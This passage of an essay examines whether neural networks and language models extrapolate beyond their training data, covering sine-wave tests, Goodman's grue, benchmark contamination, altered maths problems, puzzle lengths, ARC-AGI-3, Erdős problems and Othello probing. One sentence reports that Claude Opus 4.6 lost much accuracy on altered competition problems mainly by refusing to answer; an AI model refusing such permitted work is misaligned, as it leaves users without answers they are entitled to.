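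A weighted sum of training answers can extrapolate. The straight line through the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) gives the answer (2 − x) × 1 + (x − 1) × 2 at any x. At x = 100 this is −98 + 198 = 100, far from both training points. The formula shows how an answer is calculated from the training answers, but it doesn't limit how far from the data that answer can be correct.

### Networks made of straight pieces

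Many networks are built from units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. A network of such units can only draw straight pieces joined at corners. A very small one could calculate

y = x + 2 × max(0, x − 1) + 2 × max(0, x − 2).

This matches x² exactly at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose those were its training data.

| x | x² | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 |
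| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 494 |

Beyond x = 2 there are no more corners, so the last piece continues forever with a slope of 5. More training data between 0 and 3 would let a larger network follow the curve more closely there, but would hardly help outside that range. Even with unlimited data between 0 and 3, the last piece would at best match the curve's slope at 3, which is 6, and the network would output 51 at x = 10.

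Networks built from other units make different errors. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that networks built from two common S-shaped units, tanh and sigmoid, approach a constant value as the input moves away from the training data. The choice of unit therefore affects what a network predicts outside the data. Those predictions are sometimes correct, as when a network made of straight pieces continues a straight line.

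*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its calculation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. This is plausible when answers have to stay correct at any distance from the training data, because even a small mismatch can keep growing. But the condition is too strict in general. Newton's laws of motion are not exactly true, yet engineers have used them successfully for speeds and distances that Newton never observed.

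### One period of a sine wave

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues trained a network with tanh units on sin(x) for x between −π and π, one full period of the wave, and tested it between π and 3π. They measured the average error as a percentage of the average size of the correct answers, so a network that always answered 0 would score 100%.

| What the network receives | Error in the training range | Error from π to 3π |
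|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A network with the same design went from worse than useless to almost perfect. But one of the new inputs, sin x, is the answer, so the network only had to copy it. The inputs also repeat every 2π, so at x = 4 the network receives the same two numbers as at x = 4 − 2π (about −2.28), which is in the training range. The researchers built in the assumption that the wave repeats, so the network didn't have to discover it.

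It could not have discovered this from its training data, because a single period contains no repetition. Aguilar and colleagues compare the sine with a polynomial:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

The polynomial differs from sin x by less than 0.007 between −π and π. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 12 at 2π and about 796 at 3π. If the measurements were noisy enough, a network that learned the polynomial would do as well on any test inside the training range as one that learned the sine.

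Aguilar and colleagues also worked out how hard it is to tell two such rules apart. With 100 measurements spread evenly over the range and a typical error of 0.1 in each, any method will have at least one of the two rules that it identifies correctly no more than about 53% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Tens of thousands of measurements would be enough to tell them apart, and so would a single measurement at 2π.

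Training on other data can supply the missing assumption. Aguilar and colleagues gave the same stretch of the sine wave to TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on many other series of measurements. They did not tell it that the wave repeats, but it continued the wave with an error of 8.9%. When they gave it the polynomial instead, it again predicted a sine wave, with an error of 99.8%. Its earlier training had probably biased it towards repeating patterns, which suited the sine wave but not the polynomial.

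Changing the network's design can also help. When Dakhmouche and Gorji combined several small networks of different depths, the average squared error outside the data fell from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine wave, but rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for the tanh curve, which levels off as their standard network does. The combined network still consists of S-shaped units, so by their theorem it must eventually level off too. Their results show that a given design suits some rules and not others, which is a narrower claim than their title's suggestion that networks can't master extrapolation.

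### Copying even numbers

Freeborn describes an even simpler failure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to copy numbers, using only even numbers as examples. It copied other even numbers close to those examples but gave nonsensical answers for odd numbers. Marcus concluded that the network could interpolate but not extrapolate.

Whether copying 7 counts as extrapolation depends on how we write the numbers. If we give the network plain numbers, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so it's inside the hull of the training data. In binary, 6 is 0110, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, and every even number ends in 0. If the network receives these digits as separate inputs, all its training points have a 0 in the last place, and so does every point in their hull. The number 7 ends in 1, so it's outside the hull.

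Representing the numbers as binary digits would also explain the failure. The training procedure adjusts the parameters attached to an input in proportion to the size of that input. If the last digit is always 0 in training, the parameters attached to it keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero under weight decay. The network also learns always to output 0 in the last place, so it might turn 7 into 6. A network that took the number as a single input and multiplied it by one parameter would learn to multiply by 1 and would copy 7 correctly.

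The network's answer also fits the data. "Copy the number" and "round down to the nearest even number" give the same result for every even number. The first rule seems more obvious to us, but the training data gives no reason to prefer it.

### Underdetermination and "grue"

The same problem arises for any finite set of data. Suppose a sequence begins 2, 4, 6. The formula 2n gives 8 as the fourth number. But the formula

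2n + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

also gives 2, 4, 6 for any value of k, because the extra part is zero when n is 1, 2 or 3. The fourth number is 8 + 6k, so k = 1 gives 14 and k = −1 gives 2. By choosing k, we can make the fourth number anything we like. Philosophers say that the data underdetermine the rule.

David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century. We expect the future to resemble the past, but we can't prove by logic alone that it will, because nature could change its course without contradiction. We can't prove it from experience either, because that would assume that the past is a guide to the future. Hume concluded that we rely on habit.

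Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that expecting the future to resemble the past isn't specific enough to determine what we should predict. He defined something as "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we infer that all emeralds are green, we expect those first examined after the date to be green, but if we infer that all emeralds are grue, we expect them to be blue.

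Goodman argued that whether "grue" is an artificial word, with a definition that mentions a date, depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the artificial word, because it means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. He proposed preferring words that people have already used successfully in predictions.

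This also limits the idea that we should choose the rule that takes the fewest bits. In a language with a short word for "grue" and none for "green", the grue rule is shorter. Collecting more emeralds before the date won't help, because both rules fit them all equally well.

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a problem similar to Goodman's, but about which rule someone was following rather than which rule we should expect to hold. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If we ask her for 68 + 57, she will say 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about her past shows that she meant addition all along.

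### Whether people are different

Hume, Goodman and Kripke were writing about people, so underdetermination alone doesn't distinguish people from networks. Dakhmouche and Gorji acknowledge that extrapolation has no single correct answer unless we restrict the possible rules, and this is as true for a physicist as for a network. An adult who sees one period of a sine wave may continue it correctly because she remembers sine waves from school, whereas a network with random starting parameters has had no earlier exposure to them. TimesFM, which had been trained on many other series, is a fairer comparison, and it continued the wave reasonably well.

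People and networks could still differ in their assumptions. Dakhmouche and Gorji contrast a network trained only on smooth fluid flows, which predicts turbulent flows badly, with the equations of fluid dynamics, which cover both. But to get those equations, physicists assumed that fluids conserve mass and momentum, as other matter does, rather than only fitting a curve to smooth flows. Rocha and colleagues argue that whenever a network extrapolates well, a person has built the right structure into it. This is true of the network that received sin x and cos x. It is less convincing for TimesFM, because nobody specified that this particular series would repeat, and the model seems to have learned to predict the repetition from other data.

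A person can also find out more. Learning that the measurements come from a swinging pendulum rather than a growing plant would give her a good reason to expect repetition. She can also take another measurement at 2π, which would rule out the polynomial. A trained network that receives only x can't do either of these things. A deployed system with the right tools could do both, although it would still need assumptions about everything it had not measured.

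## How models do on problems unlike their training data

Aguilar and colleagues knew that their test points lay outside the training data because they had chosen the data themselves. Nobody outside the company that developed a commercial language model can establish this in the same way. Most developers don't disclose what they trained on, and the data may include much of the public web, so anyone who says a problem is unlike the training data has to argue for that claim.

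The main worry is contamination, where the training data contain the test problems or close copies of them. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100 questions in a test and can work out half of the others. It scores 60%, but would score only 50% on new questions of the same kind. Searching the training data for exact copies misses some contamination, because people translate, reword and discuss test questions online.

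In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the 2025 one. The models may have had more chance to learn the 2024 questions from the web.

Researchers try to avoid contamination by altering known problems, writing new ones and keeping them private, or using unsolved problems.

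### Altered school problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They replaced the names and numbers in 100 problems with blanks, then filled in each problem's blanks in 50 different ways. The steps to the answer stayed the same, so a model that had learned the method should do as well on the new versions as on the originals.

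They also made some versions harder. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. A harder version also lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills over $10, so the answer is $18. Other versions contain an irrelevant remark. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185.

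The table shows the scores of four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching each problem to similar ones in their training data rather than reasoning. They also suspected that the training data contained the original problems, because 21 of the 25 models did better on those than on a typical set of new versions.

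But changing only the names and numbers had a small effect. Phi-3-mini's score fell by 4.3 points, and a model with an 85% chance of solving each problem will often score 3 or 4 points above or below 85 on a set of 100 by luck. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 models with downloadable parameters and found a statistically significant change in only 8. It also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than GSM8K, which probably explains a little of the drop. When Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations, Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% right on GSM8K and 98.3% right on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference would account for about 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

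Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't statistically significant on their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They think someone who truly understands a question would get it right every time, whereas the critics treat each answer as a toss of a weighted coin. That standard is demanding, since people who understand arithmetic still make slips. But the models' scores varied even when only the names in the questions changed, which doesn't affect the answers.

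The irrelevant remarks are much better evidence for a sceptic. Adding them lowered Gemma's score by 57 points and o1-preview's by 15, far more than luck or larger numbers could explain. School exercises seldom include a number the pupil doesn't need, so "use every number" is a good shortcut for most of them, much as relying on the word "not" was for BERT in the argument test. The remarks take a problem outside the training distribution, where the shortcut fails. Changing only the names and numbers hardly takes a problem outside the training data in any of the four senses of extrapolation.

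### Longer puzzles

Making a problem longer tests whether a model can apply a rule beyond the range covered by its training data. Shojaee and colleagues did this with puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same rule works for any number of disks: the player moves everything above the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the rest on top of it. With n disks this takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

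"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight and soon solved nothing as more disks were added. Giving them a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt didn't help. The models also wrote less working as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they had plenty of room for more.

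*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that the tests had measured the wrong thing. Some models had stopped listing moves, with a note that this was to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for a reliable score. He also pointed out that models had scored zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. This can't be done with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed that the test had included unsolvable puzzles.

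Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks, but replied that the main result still holds because the models fail on much smaller puzzles. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. The models also made illegal moves at around move 40 of 255, so they weren't just cutting the list short.

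Accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability, though. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves in a row 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves without physical disks to work with. On this reading, the models could apply the rule, but not reliably enough to complete the longer solutions.

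Errors accumulating over many moves don't explain the river crossing failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and a model that got each move right 99% of the time would complete all 11 about 90% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger river puzzles because these are rare on the web. Another possible reason is that the Tower of Hanoi needs no search, because a rule dictates every move, while the river puzzle offers a choice of passengers for each crossing. Lawsen draws a similar contrast between the Tower of Hanoi and a block-stacking puzzle. But Shojaee and colleagues point out that an 11-move river crossing leaves far fewer possibilities to search than a 255-move tower.

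The program that Lawsen asked for doesn't settle the matter either, because textbooks and websites contain many programs for the Tower of Hanoi and a model could have memorised one. A sceptic can accept all these results as failures to extend a rule beyond its familiar range. Someone who thinks the models understood the rule can accept this too, if they also accept that a system can know a rule and still apply it badly.

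### Newer models on altered problems

The best models of 2026 are much harder to confuse in this way. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered AIME problems in 13 ways. On average, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Models with downloadable parameters lost much more accuracy, and some scored zero on certain alterations. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer.

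*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the 100 school problems from Mirzadeh and colleagues and applied each kind of change at increasing strength. Distracting material made only one of the tested models collapse, GPT-4o-mini, which is small and older. Irrelevant remarks no longer defeat the strongest models, though saying that they defeat language models was a fair summary of the 2024 results.

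Typing errors still make models less accurate. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), one kind of typing error lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on GSM8K from 97% to 82%. Another kind lowered its accuracy by an average of about 15 points across several tests when it wrote out its reasoning first, a larger drop than for any other leading system. A model receives tokens, not letters, so a typo that a reader barely notices can replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. As with Marcus's even numbers, a case's distance from the training data depends on how we encode it.

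Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and altered problems, so later developers may have trained on them or on problems made in the same way. Even if newer models are steadier, their high scores on altered problems may therefore not show how well they handle problems that are new to them.

### New games

Private problems avoid this difficulty. The organisation ARC Prize runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI, which people can do without special training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation reports the best scores only on problems it keeps private. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but every leading model scored below 1% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026.

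ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses, which are programs that send the model the state of the game and return its chosen actions to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to also keep the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and to shorten long conversations so that they fit in the model's context window.

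| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns show the same model in different deployed systems. With OpenAI's features, Astra did better with no extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. Its score in the standard harness therefore depends heavily on how well it keeps notes. The standard harness's 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models, while the 99.9% with OpenAI's features shows what the whole system can do when it keeps its earlier reasoning.

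Many reports mixed up results from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely quoted comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol used a different harness for each model. In the standard harness, the rise was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Some of the early failures also happened because models lost their earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

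Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. In another set-up, Astra could run code. It played a maze game by writing a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and the guards' patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened in the game. By testing its predictions, Astra collected more evidence as it played, which the network that saw one period of a sine wave could not do.

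These results bear on whether models can extrapolate beyond their training distribution. Developers can train on the public games and on any number of imitations, so that distribution may be wider than it looks. But if this practice lets a system work out the rules of a private game in fewer actions than most people need, the system has learned something more general than the games it practised on. It's hard to accept the scores and still say that such a system only retrieves stored solutions. However, the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize itself says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra has general intelligence.

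### Open mathematical problems

If nobody has solved a problem, no training data can contain the solution. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom's website catalogues them, and about half of those listed are still open. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test made up of 68 of these problems, which Bloom chose because he considered them difficult and important. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours.

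Of the first five models tested, only GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two, disproving one conjecture after 15 hours and proving another after 16. In further attempts with larger budgets, it solved three more. It solved one of these in two of four attempts and each of the others in one of three, so a single attempt can miss a problem that the model is able to solve. But it solved none of the remaining problems in 172 attempts. The test is harder than finding a proof, because the model also has to write the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

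Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's 6 October collection of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, in 372 groups. The number of problems matters because readers can learn little about how often a model succeeds from a list of its successes alone. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results by Astra in August, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticised the company for not saying how many attempts had failed.

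Mathematicians have only begun to check the manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. An error in the reasoning is very unlikely for those results, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the problem people wanted solved, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes of the August results. People will have to check the other results by reading them, which will take a long time because there are hundreds of papers.

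Calling a problem "open" can also be misleading. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. OpenAI's paper on the August 2026 results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

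The convex hull and the data manifold are little help with proofs, because nobody has a useful way of saying that one proof lies between two others. A proof of an open problem goes beyond the training distribution in one clear respect, since the people who wrote the training data had never produced it. Each step still follows familiar rules of logic, and most of the techniques are familiar too. A sceptic can therefore accept the proofs and say that the model recombined known techniques. How much the sceptic concedes by saying this depends on the size of the recombined pieces, as with Kamb and Ganguli's mosaics. Mathematicians also build most proofs from known techniques, and finding the combination that works is often the hard part. If at least the proofs that Lean has checked are new, a sceptic can't claim that the model only reproduces proofs it has stored.

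### The enzyme dispute

In the sciences, it can be harder to establish that a finding was new to a model. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Unpublished results can reach a model through a conversation, or through later training on that conversation. If either happened here, the answer was not new to the model, even though it was unpublished. If the group's account is correct, the group gave Claude the information, but the finding Anthropic announced may not have depended on it. To find out, someone would need to compare the findings with the text and training data the model received. Until then, a sceptic has good reason not to count the enzyme finding as extrapolation in any sense, but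 has no proof that it wasn't extrapolation.

### Physics in generated video

The clearest evidence for the sceptic comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew all the training data. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used a simple simulator to make videos of shapes that moved at a constant speed, collided, or flew in an arc. They trained diffusion models on these videos, gave the models the opening frames of new ones, and measured whether the motion they generated obeyed the simulator's laws.

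Within the range of speeds and sizes in the training videos, the models were almost perfect. On videos that combined familiar objects in unfamiliar ways, the models did better when the training data covered more combinations. But they failed at speeds and sizes outside the training range, and larger models and more data did not fix this. The models seemed to copy the most similar training video instead of applying a physical law, and they matched colour first, then size, then speed, then shape. If the training videos showed only red balls and blue squares, such a model might turn a blue ball into a square.

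This experiment directly tests whether a model extends a rule beyond the range of its training data, and the models didn't. A sceptic can accept that result, but it applies most clearly to models trained only on those videos. Nothing in the videos shows that objects obey the same law at higher speeds, just as nothing in one period of a sine wave showed the network trained on it that the wave would repeat. A generator trained on millions of varied videos might have learned that motion usually continues smoothly, as TimesFM had learned to predict repetition.

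Later work on large generators doesn't repeat this test. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks whether generated videos break five physical laws, for example by showing an object that floats or passes through another. A model can pass by imitating familiar scenes, so a good score is weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar ones. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a model is prompted for a falling apple, the apple may fall only because falling was in the prompt. Kang and colleagues gave their models opening frames without any such description.

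*World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video generators capture regularities such as objects falling and liquids flowing, but don't enforce physical laws as strict constraints. This criticism is weaker than it may seem, because people don't enforce Newton's laws when they catch a ball either, and they can still cope with a throw that is a little faster than any they have faced before. Researchers can't find out whether a commercial generator can do the same unless the company tells them which motions were in its training data.

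## What learned representations contain

When a model solves an unfamiliar problem, its answer doesn't show how the model reached it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates this with a driver, Maha, whose partner asks her to collect the children from school while she is on her way home. She has never driven to the school from there, but she comes home with the children. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, but she may also have tried every road until she found the school, or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead there. If she comes home without the children, she may still have had a map, because roadworks could have blocked every route.

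To find out how a network gets its answers, researchers examine its internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Machine learning researchers often call any such numbers a "representation", so every network has representations in that sense. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses for that reason.

### Three tests for a representation

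Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three tests for whether a system's internal state represents something: the state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. A car's fuel gauge passes all three. The needle's position depends on how much fuel is in the tank, the driver uses it to decide when to fill up, and a needle stuck at "full" misrepresents an empty tank. Wear on the driver's seat carries information about how far the car has travelled, but nobody uses it to work that out, so it doesn't represent the distance.

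"Information" has an exact meaning here, which is how much we learn about a property Z from an internal state R:

I(R; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|R)

H(Z) is our average uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(Z|R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state. Suppose half the inputs to a translation network are English and half are French, so H(Z) is 1 bit. A state that always identifies the language carries 1 bit of information about it, and a state that is right 90% of the time for each language carries about 0.53 bits. This test is easy to pass because most things correlate at least slightly with many others.

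Researchers test whether a network uses information by intervening, that is, by changing its internal state in the middle of a calculation and seeing what happens to the output. Harding's version removes the information about one property and leaves everything else unchanged. If the network then does worse, it was using that information. But it is difficult to change only one property. In "The man with the children waves at us", a network might choose "waves" over "wave" by using both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure that links the verb to "man". An intervention meant to remove only the number might also scramble the structure, and the network would then fail for a different reason.

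Harding uses a hypothetical case to show how a representation can be wrong. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects it of treating "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could change BERT's internal state so that it marks "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the original state misrepresented the word.

Correlation alone doesn't explain how a state can be wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. Many philosophers therefore appeal to function. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping blood is why hearts evolved. Beckmann and Queloz report a similar argument that training gives a language model's internal states functions by selecting them for their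 effects. If a state has the function of representing one thing, activating it for another is a mistake.

Yetman leaves out the error test. He argues that errors in a representation don't by themselves explain failure, because a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is still useful to a driver who stays on them. That is a good point about failure, but the map is still wrong about the side streets, and we can call it wrong only because it is supposed to show them.

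### Why a probe alone proves little

Researchers usually look for information in a network by training a probe, a small program that predicts some property from the network's internal activity. For the translation network, they would record the activity for thousands of sentences, label each sentence as English or French, train the probe on most of them, and test it on the rest. If the probe identifies the language of the test sentences well, the activity carries information about the language.

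*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, BERT's internal activity contains exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. A powerful enough probe could work out the property itself from either one. The paper concludes that researchers should use the best probe they can find, which makes sense for measuring how much information is there. Researchers who want to know what the rest of the network could easily use have a good reason to prefer simple probes, such as linear ones, which only calculate weighted sums of the activity.

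A probe can also pick up the wrong property. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the internal activity of Meta's LLaMA. Yetman reports that the probes were right 72% to 97% of the time, but their accuracy dropped sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably found a property that correlated with truth in the original statements, as grass correlates with cows in photographs. Yetman replies that the internal activity still carried information about truth, if only indirectly. This is correct, but it doesn't support the claim that the model represented truth.

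A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore tests which properties BERT uses to predict words, by removing information about a property and checking whether the predictions change. A failed probe doesn't prove much either, because the information may be there in a form that the probe can't detect, as happened in the best-known experiment of this kind.

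### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's colour. Every move must flip at least one disc, so a player has to know the colours of the discs on the board to know which moves are legal.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model was given no board or rules, only lists of moves such as "E3", each coded as an arbitrary symbol. On new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a second copy without any games that began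 with it. On games that did begin with that move, this copy still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then tried to read the board from the network's activity. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes that were themselves small networks got as few as 1.7% wrong, against about 26% for an untrained network. The trained network seemed to represent the board, but in a form too complicated for linear probes to read well.

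Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents the board linearly and that the earlier linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network tracks whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. The players alternate, so a linear probe, which uses the same weights every turn, that picks out the black discs on one turn will pick out the white ones on the next.

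| Type of probe | What it had to identify | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Small network | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, opponent's or empty | 99.6% |

Both teams also tested whether the network used this information. Li and colleagues changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc flipped, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They had to repeat the change in several layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the real position. In 1,000 positions that can occur in a game, the top moves included an average of 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 without the change. In 1,000 positions that can't occur, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59, and the network can't have memorised the right moves for those positions. Nanda and colleagues got a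 similar result just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity.

These experiments are strong evidence that the network represents the board. Its internal state carries information about the position, the network uses that information, and training rewarded it for getting the position right. After an intervention, the network represents the position incorrectly and makes moves that fit the incorrect position. But researchers caused those errors. The evidence would be even stronger if they took an illegal move that the network made without intervention, corrected the square it had represented wrongly, and found that its next move was legal.

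The network uses more than its representation of the board. From about halfway through a game, it often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has a simpler method for late positions, when most empty squares are legal. But changing its representation of the board in those positions still changed its moves, so it apparently uses both methods. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could read the board even from a network with only one layer, so a network doesn't need much depth to learn a good approximation of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested several other language models with new kinds of probe.

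### Colours and bridges in language models

It's much harder to know what to look for in a language model's representations than in the Othello network's, because language models train on text about almost everything, while Othello has only 64 squares and a few rules.

In an experiment Yetman cites, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, such as 255, 165, 0 for orange, all from one part of the spectrum. They then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The model might have remembered such codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the colours, which gave each name the wrong code but preserved the distances between colours. The model did about as well, at 36%. When they shuffled the names at random, it got only 13%. This suggests that the model had learned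 how colours are arranged, and not only a list of codes. The experiment tested only the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show how the model produced its answers.

A sceptic could say that the model retrieves approximate matches instead of exact ones. Suppose a program translates English words into French by comparing pairs of letters. It has never seen "kitty", but "kitty" shares more pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so the program gives the French word for "kitten". Yetman replies that such a program still uses representations, since it compares the new word with stored descriptions of other words. I(R; Z) may be high when Z is spelling, but the program represents only the letters in a word and not the animal the word names. It is therefore much easier to show that a model has representations than to show that it represents the things we care about.

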